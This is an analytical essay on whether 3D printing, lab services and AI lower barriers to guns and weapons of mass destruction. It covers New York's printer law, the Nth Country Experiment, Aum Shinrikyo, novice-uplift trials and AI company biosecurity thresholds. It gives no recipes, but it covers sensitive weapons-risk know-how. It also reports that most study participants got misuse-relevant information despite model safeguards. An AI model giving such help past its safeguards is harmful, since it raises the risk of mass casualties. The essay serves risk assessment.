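In May 2026 New York became the first state to require that 3D printers block the printing of gun parts. A panel of experts will write standards for software that compares every design with a library of gun parts and blocks any that are too similar. The requirement will begin in 2029 at the earliest, or later if the panel finds that the technology is not ready. California has considered a similar bill but had not decided on it by late August, and Colorado and Washington have also worked on printed-gun laws.

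A representative of Physna, which makes software for comparing shapes, told a seminar on the bills that the technology was mature and ready for this use. At the same seminar, the Dartmouth engineer Solomon Diamond compared it to a phone app that identifies flowers from photographs. The comparison leaves out the main difficulty, which is that designers can change a gun's shape to avoid identification.

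The printing trade's chief objection to gun-detection laws for 3D printers is that criminals can evade them. Bill Decker, the head of the Association of 3D Printing, says his group supports the legislation but that "it's not going to work", because criminals will alter the designs or print elsewhere. Stevenson (2026), in *Why US States Are Pursuing 3D Printer Gun-Detection Laws*, calls reliable blocking basically impossible, arguing that software might recognise particular shapes but there are countless ways around it.

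Rory Mir of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, worries that the software would also block harmless objects. A pipe or wall hook can look like a gun part, and stricter detection would block more of them. If printers had to send each design to an online service for checking, their owners would also lose privacy over unpublished art and commercial work. The National Rifle Association regards homemade guns as an old American tradition and objects that the rules restrict only people who obey the law.

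Zvi Mowshowitz argues that safeguards on AI models can be worth having even if experts can defeat them, and the same may be true of software that blocks printers from making guns. A 14-year-old with a new printer might well give up if it won't print a gun. But the argument is weaker for guns made from shared files, because one skilled person can alter a design until it gets past the software, then post the new version for the 14-year-old to download. The software would have to recognise new versions about as quickly as designers released them. It also wouldn't affect the millions of printers that people already own.

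Defenders and critics of blocking disagree partly about how much it would burden other users. If it stopped a third of printed guns and never interfered with anyone else, few people outside the gun-rights movement would mind. But if it also rejected one harmless design in 100, it would inconvenience millions of hobbyists and businesses for a modest gain. Nobody can weigh the benefit against the burden until the New York panel has a system to test.

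### What each side can fairly claim

Defenders of open access have a good case that most people with 3D printers do not want to make illegal guns. There are more than 3 million printers in the world and 186 known cases, which is fewer than one case for every 16,000 printers. Even if the real number were a hundred times higher, there would be only about one for every 160. The predicted wave of printed-gun massacres has also not happened in the 13 years since Wilson released his files. Banning 3D printers in 2013 would have prevented a fairly small amount of violence and deprived people of a very useful machine.

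The harm from 3D-printed guns stayed small because few people tried to make them, many of those who did could have found another gun, and each gun could hurt only people within range. People printing toys and spare parts did nothing to stop those printing guns, so the small harm does not show that good users protected anyone from bad ones.

The critics' best evidence is how quickly the barrier fell. In about seven years, volunteers went from a pistol that broke after a few shots to guns that people use in crime and war, and no government managed to remove the files from circulation. New York's printer rule will take effect at least 16 years after the Liberator appeared, a delay that a society can tolerate when the weapon is a pistol. With delays this long, an assessment of a new capability can be accurate when written and badly out of date before the law responds.

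The critics cannot assume the same thing will happen with every weapon. Gun designers had to replace only a few controlled parts, and they could test each attempt cheaply and share the result. Someone who printed excellent parts for a nuclear bomb would still need plutonium or highly enriched uranium.

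## Materials and hands-on skill as barriers to weapons of mass destruction

Someone who has a weapon design still has to build the weapon. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Pakistani nuclear scientist Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood met Osama bin Laden in Afghanistan and showed him a sketch of how to build a nuclear bomb. Bin Laden claimed to have the nuclear material already. Peter Bergen, writing for the Combating Terrorism Center, thinks this was almost certainly false and that al-Qaeda had probably bought radioactive waste. The group never came close to building a bomb, even though it had a drawing, money and an expert who shared its views.

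### The parts of the barrier

A group trying to build a nuclear, biological or chemical weapon needs at least six things. The first four are information about what to make and how, the materials, the equipment, and the hands-on skill to use them. The group also needs organisation, which means finding the right people, dividing the work and getting honest reports on progress. Finally, it needs secrecy, because police or intelligence agencies will try to stop the project if they notice it.

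AI works on data, so it affects the physical parts of this list mainly through machines that turn files into objects. For this reason, *Revolution or Evolution?* (Bajema and Zarka, 2025) calls 3D printing and gene synthesis bridges between the digital and physical worlds. The table gives rough judgements of what four tools could change.

| Part of the barrier | 3D printer | DNA synthesis service | Automated laboratory | AI adviser |
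|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Little | Little | Some, through stored methods | A great deal |
| Materials | Little | Some genetic material | Little | Little |
| Equipment | Some parts | Replaces some | Replaces some, by renting it out | Little |
| Hands-on skill | Replaces some machining | Replaces the skill of making DNA | Replaces routine handling | Some, by explaining failures |
| Organisation | Little | Little | Fewer technicians | Could replace some specialists |
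| Secrecy | Avoids some suppliers | Leaves a record with a company | Lets the operator see the work | Depends on who runs the model |

People who rely on a service instead of their own skill usually have less secrecy. Ordering DNA or sending work to an automated laboratory gives a company's staff a chance to notice, while using a printer at home or an open-weight model on a private computer involves nobody else.

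### The Nth Country Experiment

In the spring of 1964, the Livermore laboratory in California, which designs American nuclear weapons, asked two physicists with new doctorates to design a nuclear bomb using only open sources. A third joined in 1965, and one of the first two left in 1966. The project was called the Nth Country Experiment because officials wondered which country would get the bomb next and how hard it would be to build. The National Security Archive (2025) has published the declassified records. The physicists could use the laboratory's computers, but they could communicate with the committee supervising them only in writing, so that facial expressions would not give them clues.

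By 1967 they had a design detailed enough for a machine shop to build, though nobody built it. After their last briefing, James Frank, an experienced weapons designer, told them it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as the Hiroshima bomb. The Nuclear Museum notes that two of the laboratory's reviewers disagreed with some of the physicists' calculations, but censors have removed so much of the critique that outsiders cannot tell how serious the errors were.

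The experiment is strong evidence that keeping designs secret will not stop capable people for long. But Frank doubted that just any three physicists could have done it, and ranked these three in the top quarter of Americans with physics doctorates. The three also knew that a bomb was possible, which the scientists of the Second World War did not. That fits Nielsen's worry that knowing this can be most of what a person needs.

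The physicists assumed that their imaginary country would supply the plutonium, along with explosives plants and workshops. According to the records, a reactor and processing plants would cost about $60 million, or roughly $600 million in today's money, plus $10 million a year to run with several hundred staff. The design took about three person-years of work.

An AI system that could design a bomb as well as these physicists would therefore give its user a design that talented people could already produce in 1967. It might also allow less talented people to produce one, but the plutonium would cost them just as much. Robert Selden, one of the three, said after 2001 that a terrorist group could build a nuclear weapon if its members were "really technically savvy" and had a lot of resources.

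### Can a country print its way to a bomb?

Volpe and Kroenig (2015) argue in *3-D Printing the Bomb?* that getting the parts is one of the hardest tasks in building a nuclear weapon. A country that tries to buy or make parts for gas centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, runs into obstacles and alerts other governments. They warn that with a printer and the right files, it could make many of these parts itself, quickly and with little skill, before anyone noticed. Their warning is about governments, which can pay for uranium, buildings and staff, so even if they are right, it would be weak evidence about what a lone attacker could do.

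Amy Nelson answered them a month later in *The Truth About 3-D Printing and Nuclear Proliferation* (2015). She pointed out that exporting countries already controlled the special steel needed for centrifuge parts, including the powder a printer would use. Printed parts also needed a great deal of finishing by experts. Nelson thought printed guns were the more immediate danger, since people had already downloaded files for them more than 100,000 times.

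Kelley (2017) was more dismissive in *Is Three-dimensional (3D) Printing a Nuclear Proliferation Tool?*, written for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. A printed part can match its drawing exactly and still behave differently from a cast or forged one, because the material has different properties. Plutonium powder and high explosives are also hard to get. Kelley concluded that in most cases printing gives no advantage to a terrorist group, or even a state, trying to build a weapon in secret.

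Volpe himself later co-chaired a workshop on the subject, and its rapporteur, Shoaf, wrote that the risks were "mostly theoretical at this point". The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Additive Manufacturing Fact Sheet* (2023) identifies enrichment equipment and missiles as the main concern. In the newest assessment, the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR, 2026) reports that specialists who met in February warned against overstating what printers can do, since printers make components and not complete weapon systems. The specialists worried more about design files, which cross borders easily and are hard for export officials to monitor. They also said that AI is reducing the skill needed to use the printers.

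Ten years of better printers have therefore not produced the cascade of new nuclear states that Volpe and Kroenig feared, but they have not shown the argument about parts to be wrong either. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, revive it by adding AI, which could guide less experienced staff through work that used to need specialists. They model a race between a country's ability to hide a weapons programme, P, and other countries' ability to find it, D. The gap between them is

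RAI = P − D

where RAI stands for Relative Advantage Index. A positive value favours the country that is hiding. They set P at 20 and D at 50 today, so the index starts at −30. If P doubled twice while D stayed the same, the index would reach +30. Allison and Herzog expect P to grow smoothly, because commercial demand improves AI and printers, and D to rise in jumps after a crisis. For example, inspectors got wider powers only after the discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991.

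The starting values come from a general view that detectors are ahead, not from measurements. Allison and Herzog offer the model to organise the argument, not to forecast. Its most useful point for judging AI is that inspectors have concentrated on fissile material, the plutonium or highly enriched uranium in a bomb, because it is both the main constraint and the best warning. People can assemble a weapon in a small laboratory, where it is hard to observe, but making fissile material usually takes large plants or gives off detectable emissions.

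Over a year, Bajema and Zarka surveyed specialists on all three kinds of weapon and held a workshop with them. The specialists expect AI to make nuclear programmes more efficient over the next five to ten years without making nuclear weapons accessible to many more actors. They gave these opinions by September 2025, and AI has advanced a great deal since, so their judgements about advice and design may already be out of date. Their judgement about fissile material should last longer, because enriching uranium requires material and equipment that a better AI model can't supply.

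### Aum Shinrikyo

Chemical and biological weapons have no equivalent of fissile material. Many of the ingredients and machines have ordinary uses, and a determined group can often buy them. The best-documented case of a group that did is the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo.

Aum had tens of thousands of followers, hundreds of millions of dollars and scientists among its recruits. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2011), in *Aum Shinrikyo*, reconstructed its weapons programmes from interviews and correspondence with former leaders, and judged the biological programme a failure. According to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), a news report on the study, the cult's leading biologist had worked on viruses, but it was trying to grow bacteria. Contamination spoiled its batches. One member fell into a vat that was supposed to contain botulinum toxin and nearly drowned, but showed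 no sign of poisoning. A pump for spreading anthrax "spouted like a whale". Members also drove trucks around Tokyo to spray two American naval bases, an airport, the parliament and the Imperial Palace, but every attempt failed.

Aum's chemical programme worked better than its biological one. Aum made the nerve agent sarin and released it in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Wittes (2011), in *New CNAS Report on Aum Shinrikyo*, reports 13 deaths and 6,252 injuries in Tokyo. The two attacks together killed 20 people. Danzig, a former Secretary of the US Navy, attributed the difference between the programmes to the kind of skill involved. A trained chemist can "follow the recipe", he said, but "you need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab". Aum struggled to spread either kind of weapon effectively.

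The cult's structure also hindered its weapons work. Its leaders did the key work themselves, which kept the programmes secret but cut the leaders off from people with better skills. Some of them exaggerated their progress to please the cult's founder, Shoko Asahara. Occasional police action, or the expectation of it, made the cult shelve its programmes several times, although Danzig and colleagues call the police "remarkably lax" and Japan had no law that specifically banned making poison gas.

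Bergen takes Aum as evidence that even rich groups with scientists could not build true weapons of mass destruction. He adds that Islamic State, which at its height ruled more people than live in New York City, managed only weak mustard gas. Danzig and colleagues, however, conclude that Aum's chemical programme was more capable than the subway attack suggested. They also conclude that, because Aum failed before it succeeded, a group's failures may be a warning that it will eventually succeed.

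Aum's case shows that money and scientific training were not enough in the 1990s, even with weak policing. It is weaker evidence about a group with a good AI adviser. Such a system might have told Aum that its virologist was wrong for the job and helped him find out why the batches failed. But it could not have done the laboratory work, and its advice would have depended on reports from leaders who were exaggerating.

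### What weapons scientists had to learn

Governments with far more money than Aum also struggled with biological weapons. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, interviewed former American and Soviet bioweapons scientists, technicians and managers. In *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, she says this work led her to think that the hard part is knowledge, much of it tacit. An experienced scientist may notice that a dish of cells looks "happy", for instance, but be unable to explain how. She argues that people think these weapons are easy to make because they assume, as with nuclear weapons, that the hard part is getting the material, and biological materials are easy to get.

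When the Soviet Union opened a bioweapons centre called Vector in the 1970s, it recruited excellent virologists from a nearby university. They needed about five years to learn the work, even with training from scientists at another weapons site. Veterans of the American programme, which began without any such experience, said it took about two decades before they felt they knew enough. Skill with one microbe often didn't transfer to another, so a team that switched microbes often had to start again. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley counts only the American and Soviet programmes as successes, and thinks their success was limited.

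Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to Bioweapons*, found that how a programme is managed can also help or block its work, and that secrecy makes it harder for members to share knowledge. South Africa's small state programme and Aum ran into the same problems as the large programmes. *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development*, a study of a former Soviet plant in Kazakhstan, likewise concludes that money, recipes, equipment and buildings are not enough to produce a weapon.

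Ben Ouagrham-Gormley often asked veterans of bioweapons programs whether a terrorist group could make a biological weapon. One Russian scientist said that of course it could, easily. But when she asked him to describe the whole process, at each stage he thought of something else the group would have to know, and he eventually admitted that it wasn't so simple. American veterans reacted the same way. Experts may forget how difficult the steps are because they have become easy for them.

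These programmes set a high standard, however, because armies wanted weapons they could produce in quantity, store and use predictably. A terrorist who cared only about causing an outbreak could accept something much cruder. The veterans also trained before most of the tools in a modern laboratory existed, since the United States ended its programme in 1969 and the Soviet programme ended in the early 1990s.

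### Kits, services and automation

In many cases, laboratory work that once took skill can now be bought. In the mid-1980s, biologists copied a stretch of DNA by repeatedly moving tubes by hand between baths at different temperatures. A machine now does this, and companies sell the ingredients ready-mixed with instructions. An international project took 13 years and roughly $3 billion to read the first human genome. A commercial service will now read a person's genome for a few hundred dollars, and the customer only has to send in a sample. Laboratories also order custom DNA from companies.

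A skill that is rare in one decade can therefore be sold as a kit in the next. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments that rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier create a false sense of security. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who taught himself enough chemistry to make a bomb, and past efforts by scientists to write down the steps for working with viruses. The Norwegian's case is good evidence that a patient amateur can follow a difficult recipe, but Danzig would say that recipes work best in chemistry.

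The written steps are a stronger challenge to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument. Some tacit knowledge can't be put into words, but some is called tacit only because nobody has bothered to write it down. An AI adviser that draws on thousands of written accounts of failed experiments could supply much of this second kind, and it might learn to recognise "happy" cells from photographs. The person taking its advice would still have no practice doing the work by hand.

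By 2026, AI can clearly design simple viruses. In August, Stanford scientists announced that they had made 16 new viruses designed with an AI program. These viruses infect bacteria, not people, and Bergen notes that such work remains highly complex and needs special laboratories. In 2022, researchers at an American drug company adapted a model for finding medicines to find poisons instead, and it produced thousands of candidates within hours. Cronin pointed out that nobody knew whether chemists could make these molecules or whether they would be stable. Drug companies search for medicines in the same way, and few of the compounds they find are worth producing.

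Falling prices and better designs do not show how many untrained people could complete dangerous work. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) argues that the important evidence is what a person can do at the laboratory bench, including the small decisions that written methods leave out. Researchers have begun to test this with beginners. The attack record is only indirect evidence of beginners' ability. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* reports that American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedical science every year and that biological attacks are still extremely rare, but that doesn't show how well an angry beginner would do.

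Companies develop kits for jobs that many customers want done. Hospitals and universities pay for easier ways to read DNA, much as people printing toys paid for the printers that gunmakers use. Some steps in making a biological weapon exist only in weapons programmes, according to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, so nobody sells a kit for them. Allison and Herzog similarly argue that specialised AI appears only where some industry will pay for it. They think general models are different, because developers improve a model's scientific reasoning to sell it to ordinary businesses, and the same reasoning can apply to weapons. If Allison and Herzog are right, AI could give advice on the steps that no kit covers.

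### Does easing one step make the whole chain easier?

In Sandberg and Nelson's model, the hardest step limits an attacker most, but making the other steps easier can still raise the risk. Suppose a project has four necessary steps, and a beginner has a 50% chance of completing each of the first three and a 1% chance of completing the last. The chance of finishing is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.01, or one in 800. If a tool made success at the first three steps certain, the chance of finishing would rise eightfold to one in 100, the most that help with those steps could achieve. If the tool instead raised the chance of completing the last step to 50%, the chance of finishing would be one in 16.

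A remaining hard step is a reason to dismiss new tools only if it is hard enough for the number of people trying. With the 120 attempts a year from the earlier example, raising each attempt's chance of success from one in 800 to one in 100 would raise the yearly chance of at least one success from about 14% to 70%. Someone who cannot get fissile material cannot build a nuclear weapon, however easy the other steps become. Biological weapons are harder to judge because their hardest step probably depends on skill, which varies from person to person and can improve.

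The calculation also assumes that nobody can bypass the hard step. Designers of printed guns did so by replacing controlled parts with ordinary hardware.

Making some steps easier can also help a group with a hard step, because it leaves more time and money for repeated tries. With a 1% chance of success each time, 100 independent tries would give a 63% chance of at least one success. Aum had the money and patience to keep trying. But each try also risks arrest. If each one carried a 1% chance of success and a 5% chance of arrest, a group that never gave up would have a one in six chance of succeeding before being arrested.

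## Trials of whether AI helps people do dangerous biology

Aum's biologists failed, and the Soviet recruits needed years to learn their work, but neither group could ask an AI system why a batch had gone wrong. To measure how much AI changes this, researchers can give beginners a harmless task that resembles dangerous work, let half of them use AI, and compare how far the two groups get.

The early studies compared written plans and answers, with no laboratory work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes two from 2024. OpenAI found that GPT-4 gave 100 participants at most a mild gain in accuracy, small enough to be chance. The RAND Corporation found no significant difference between attack plans that people wrote with AI and without it. Both results are now mainly of historical interest, because the models were far weaker than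 today's.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people around Boston who had at most two weeks of practical experience with the techniques involved. Four in five were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. A statistician randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and AI, and 76 to use the internet alone. In the summer of 2025, the participants worked in a laboratory four hours a day, five days a week, for eight weeks.

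The tasks resembled the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, but with a harmless virus that doctors use in gene therapy. In the three core tasks, participants had to keep human cells alive while repeatedly moving them to fresh dishes, join pieces of DNA correctly, and get cells to produce the virus. They also had to measure small volumes of liquid and test for RNA. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how, and the list of supplies included things they did not need. They could try each task as often as they liked. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

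Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, though chance could explain each difference. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without. If AI had no effect, a gap that large in its favour would turn up about 6% of the time. Among the 128 people who came to nearly every session, the gap was wider (79.7% against 62.5%) and unlikely to be chance, but that comparison leaves out people who gave up. The AI group also succeeded in growing cells about six days sooner.

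In the group without AI, 55.3% of beginners learned to judge by eye whether cells are healthy, using websites and videos for eight weeks with no teacher. This skill is a standard example of tacit knowledge, and the researchers had expected beginners to find it difficult. So people can learn at least some of what is described as tacit skill from YouTube, which both groups rated as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model.

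### Why nine successes settle so little

So few people finished that two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. The 95% interval for the ratio of the AI group's completion rate to the other group's runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the completion rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by more than 2.5.

Hong and colleagues planned the trial expecting 18.8% of participants to finish without AI and 40.4% with it, but the tasks turned out to be much harder. At the completion rates they saw, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of finishing (a rise from about 7% to 12%). The trial is much better evidence against a very large effect, since the planning figures implied that about 31 people in the AI group would finish and four did.

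The researchers also combined all five tasks in one statistical model that allowed for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and that there was about an 85% probability that AI helped at all. They added this analysis afterwards, so it deserves less weight than the one they had committed to in advance. It also relies more on tasks that many people completed, such as growing cells, than on those that nearly everyone failed.

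Counting only finishers also doesn't show how far the others got. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and found that, for every step but one, a larger share of the AI group than of the other group reached it. The exception was the final step of the DNA task. How far people got matters because the trial stopped after eight weeks and an attacker can keep going. Someone who has reached the last step may finish in week twelve, while someone who never worked out which supplies to order probably won't. But AI may also get people to a hard step sooner and leave them stuck there.

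In the DNA task, the models often suggested wrong sequences and wrong supplies. The AI group sent in their first orders sooner than the internet group, but their orders were correct about as often. Over the eight weeks, the AI group came to think AI was less helpful, while the internet group became more convinced that it would have helped them. People who used AI more did no better at growing cells than people who used it less.

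A smaller trial found a bigger difference, but it had far too few people to be reliable. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, none with laboratory experience, to make bacteria produce proinsulin, which the body turns into insulin. Three of the five people with ChatGPT o1 succeeded on their first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. After a second attempt, the AI group had four successes and the other group had two or three (the paper's figures are inconsistent). Experts also helped people who were stuck, which would have narrowed any gap. The team also tried a version of ChatGPT that could use video, and it often told people to press a red button on machines without one.

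### Four times as accurate at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a very different result for tasks done entirely at a computer. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The tasks came from eight sets of difficult questions and exercises, several of them about viruses. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered the written questions, alternating between working with AI and without it. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, did longer exercises that lasted up to 13 hours.

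Experts without AI had answered four of the question sets, and the novices with AI beat them on three. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so the comparison may favor the novices. The written results also come from only ten people, but an effect this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

Both studies used much the same models, so newer models do not explain the gap between them. A better explanation is that the AI can do the whole of a computer task, leaving the novice only to pass on its answer, whereas in a lab the novice still has to handle the cells. Zhang and colleagues found that on computer tasks the models working alone often scored higher than the novices using them, so many novices would have done better by copying the models' answers.

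Hong and colleagues suggest a further reason. Experts write the test questions, using the right technical language and including the relevant facts. A beginner whose cells are dying has to notice the problem, work out which details matter, describe them to the AI and judge whether the reply makes sense. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded any photographs, even though the models could read them.

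The two results are fairly consistent if, by mid-2025, AI had made it much easier to know what to do but only a little easier to do it. Machines may turn some of the practical difficulty into a problem of knowing what to do. Chan and colleagues describe three experiments in which an OpenAI model wrote instructions for a laboratory robot, which then assembled DNA correctly. A novice with such a robot would need less manual skill but would still have to obtain the robot and the materials.

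Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants had little difficulty getting information with potential for misuse, despite the models' safeguards. That was in 2025, and the companies have changed their safeguards since.

### What forecasters expected

Before the laboratory results came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compares the answers of virologists, biosecurity experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). The table gives the median prediction for the share of novices who would complete the three core tasks.

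| Group | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists did worst, even though they knew the most about the work. The groups are small, so the differences between them could be due to chance. Still, the result fits what Ben Ouagrham-Gormley saw among weapons scientists, who at first forgot how much a beginner would have to learn.

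Parry and colleagues also asked how likely people were to cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 or did $1 trillion of damage. The question covered laboratory accidents as well as attacks. The median answer was 0.3%. After seeing the trial's results, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%. They had expected AI to more than double the completion rate, and AI had not raised the rate at all, yet most of them barely changed their estimates. Presumably they thought the danger depended mostly on other things, such as motives, accidents or people who already had the skills.

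Their answers to a hypothetical question were consistent with this. If a repeat of the trial found 25% of novices succeeding with AI and 5% without, the median estimate for the outbreak would a little more than double, to 0.7%. If half of the participants succeeded, it would be 1.3%. The forecasters did not expect such results soon. Their median prediction for the AI group's success rate was 7% if the trial were repeated in 2026 and 11% in 2030. The forecasters were guessing about rare events and had just misjudged a common one, so their estimates are more useful for showing how informed people connect laboratory skill with outbreaks than for measuring the risk.

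### Models have moved faster than trials

AI companies released four new leading models during the eight weeks of the laboratory trial. Luca Righetti, one of its senior authors, writes in a post for METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that careful trials take too long to run before every release. He proposes running them about twice a year to check whether quicker tests are still reliable. Finding people who can organise a trial is a bigger obstacle than money. This one cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year.

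Righetti's proposal depends on being able to undo a release. If a trial finds that a closed model is more dangerous than its developer thought, the developer can tighten the safeguards, and a few months of extra risk may be tolerable. He says this reasoning fails for irreversible releases, including any open-weight model. He also wants companies to build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because good ones take months to develop.

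In September 2026, Chan and colleagues still relied on the 2025 trial for evidence of what novices can do in a laboratory with AI. Much of the evidence on newer models comes from system cards, the documents in which companies describe how they tested a model, and most of those tests end with a written plan.

In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports a trial with biologists who had doctorates or similar training but no background in weapons. They had 16 hours to write a complete laboratory procedure for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Twelve of them used a version of Mythos Preview without its usual refusals, and six had only the internet. Graders looked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure. The Mythos Preview group averaged 4.3 critical failures, and Anthropic would have regarded an average below 1.8 as notable. The group's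 procedures were significantly better than those of the internet-only group, but the best had two critical failures, and nobody in the trial wrote a complete procedure.

People who used the older Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 critical failures, while those who used its predecessor, Opus 4.5, in an earlier trial averaged 5.6. The newer model probably did not make biologists worse, so differences of this size may come from small groups and changed conditions (the earlier participants could spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three). Mythos Preview alone averaged 4.0, about the same as when a trained biologist used it. The test is stricter than real life because someone in a laboratory would discover and correct some of the mistakes, but it is also easier because laboratory work is difficult even for experts who have a perfect procedure, as Anthropic points out.

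Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make and use a known weapon that could cause a catastrophe. It crosses CB-2 if it can replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new one. In June 2026 Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models, and thought that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

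The CB-1 rating is a precaution. In the September card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says it is difficult to be fully confident whether a model passes that threshold, and that it has "conservatively" assumed its recent models do. OpenAI takes a similar precaution. It rated ChatGPT agent "High" for biology and chemistry when it released the model in 2025, while saying it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It also treated its GPT-5.6 models as High in August 2026. These ratings mean that the companies can no longer rule out the danger, not that they have shown a novice can make a weapon with the model.

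Models have clearly kept improving at the knowledge side of the work. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that GPT-5.6 Sol beat every model the group had previously tested on three of its four sets of biology questions. Results from tests of planning are more mixed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes results from Anthropic's November card for Mythos 5.2, in which participants had 16 hours for one of two scenarios. In the biological scenario, which involved viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in that time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Claude Opus 5.5. Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still overrated small variations on existing research as new ideas.

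These are impressions from participants and graders, and a real comparison group would be better evidence. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 has not crossed CB-2, but he doubts that this way of testing will give warning before some model does. Each new model looks like a modest improvement on the last, and there is no stated score that would change the rating.

According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. Tests of what the model can do without safeguards therefore measure capabilities that most users can't access. Everyone would have access to them if a developer released an equally capable model with open weights.

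### What a rise in s would do

The earlier example had 120 attempts at mass harm a year, each with a chance s of succeeding. The table shows the yearly chance of at least one success if AI multiplied s by 1.4 or by five. The 1.4 is the estimate for a typical task in the laboratory trial, and the five comes from the question to the forecasters. The starting values of s are still invented.

| s before the uplift | No uplift | 1.4-fold | Fivefold |
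|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 70% | 82% | over 99% |
| 0.1% | 11% | 15% | 45% |
| 0.01% | 1.2% | 1.7% | 5.8% |

The starting value matters more than the uplift, because a fivefold rise from 0.01% still leaves less risk than 0.1% with no uplift. The estimate is also uncertain because the trial's interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62. Starting from 0.01%, that would put the yearly chance anywhere between 0.9% and 3.1%.

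When the risk is small, multiplying s by five multiplies the risk by nearly five, but the forecasters only doubled their estimates or raised them slightly more. Their estimates were consistent if they thought that only part of the risk depended on novices' laboratory skill. If a third of the risk grows in proportion to that skill, and the rest comes from accidents, states and people who are already trained, a fivefold uplift would multiply the total risk by 2.3, as their medians imply.

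The trial's completion rates are far too high to use as s in the formula. With the 6.6% who finished without AI as s, 120 attempts a year would produce about eight catastrophes. Participants were paid for their time and given a safe, fully equipped laboratory and all the materials. An attacker would have to find these things without attracting attention. Hong and colleagues also simplified some of the work and split it into separate tasks, so nobody had to carry one project from start to finish. Participants did not have to work with a dangerous organism or spread it.

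Other features of the trial could make it understate what a real attacker would achieve. An attacker might spend years on the project, get help from friends or be much more determined than a student with a summer job. Righetti adds that people may learn to use AI better, and that other developers may build tools that make a model more useful. He doesn't think anyone yet knows whether trials like this overestimate or underestimate how much AI helps people outside them.

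The 1.4-fold ratio may not apply to a real attack either, because an attacker's hardest step may lie outside the laboratory. But small gains can compound, and a 1.4-fold improvement at each of four independent steps would make success at all four 3.8 times as likely. The trial shows little sign of compounding. The same statistical model estimated only a 1.3-fold gain for completing all three core tasks, although the interval (0.69 to 2.35) is wide.

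### Novices or people with some training?

Most of the laboratory research has been on novices, like Amodei's disturbed loner. Chan and colleagues think that people with some university biology may gain more, because they can ask precise questions and judge the answers. Specialists would mostly gain speed. An organised group could pool its members' skills to turn better information into results. A state already has staff and laboratories, so it might gain little proportionally but more in absolute terms.

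Anthropic's tests give this some support. Five teams, each with a biologist and someone skilled at using AI, used Mythos 5.1 to try to design a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the biologists specialised in plant disease, and the other three had trained in neighbouring fields. The specialists' teams scored only slightly higher. The graders couldn't reliably tell which plans were theirs, and the best team without a specialist beat one of the specialist teams on every measure.

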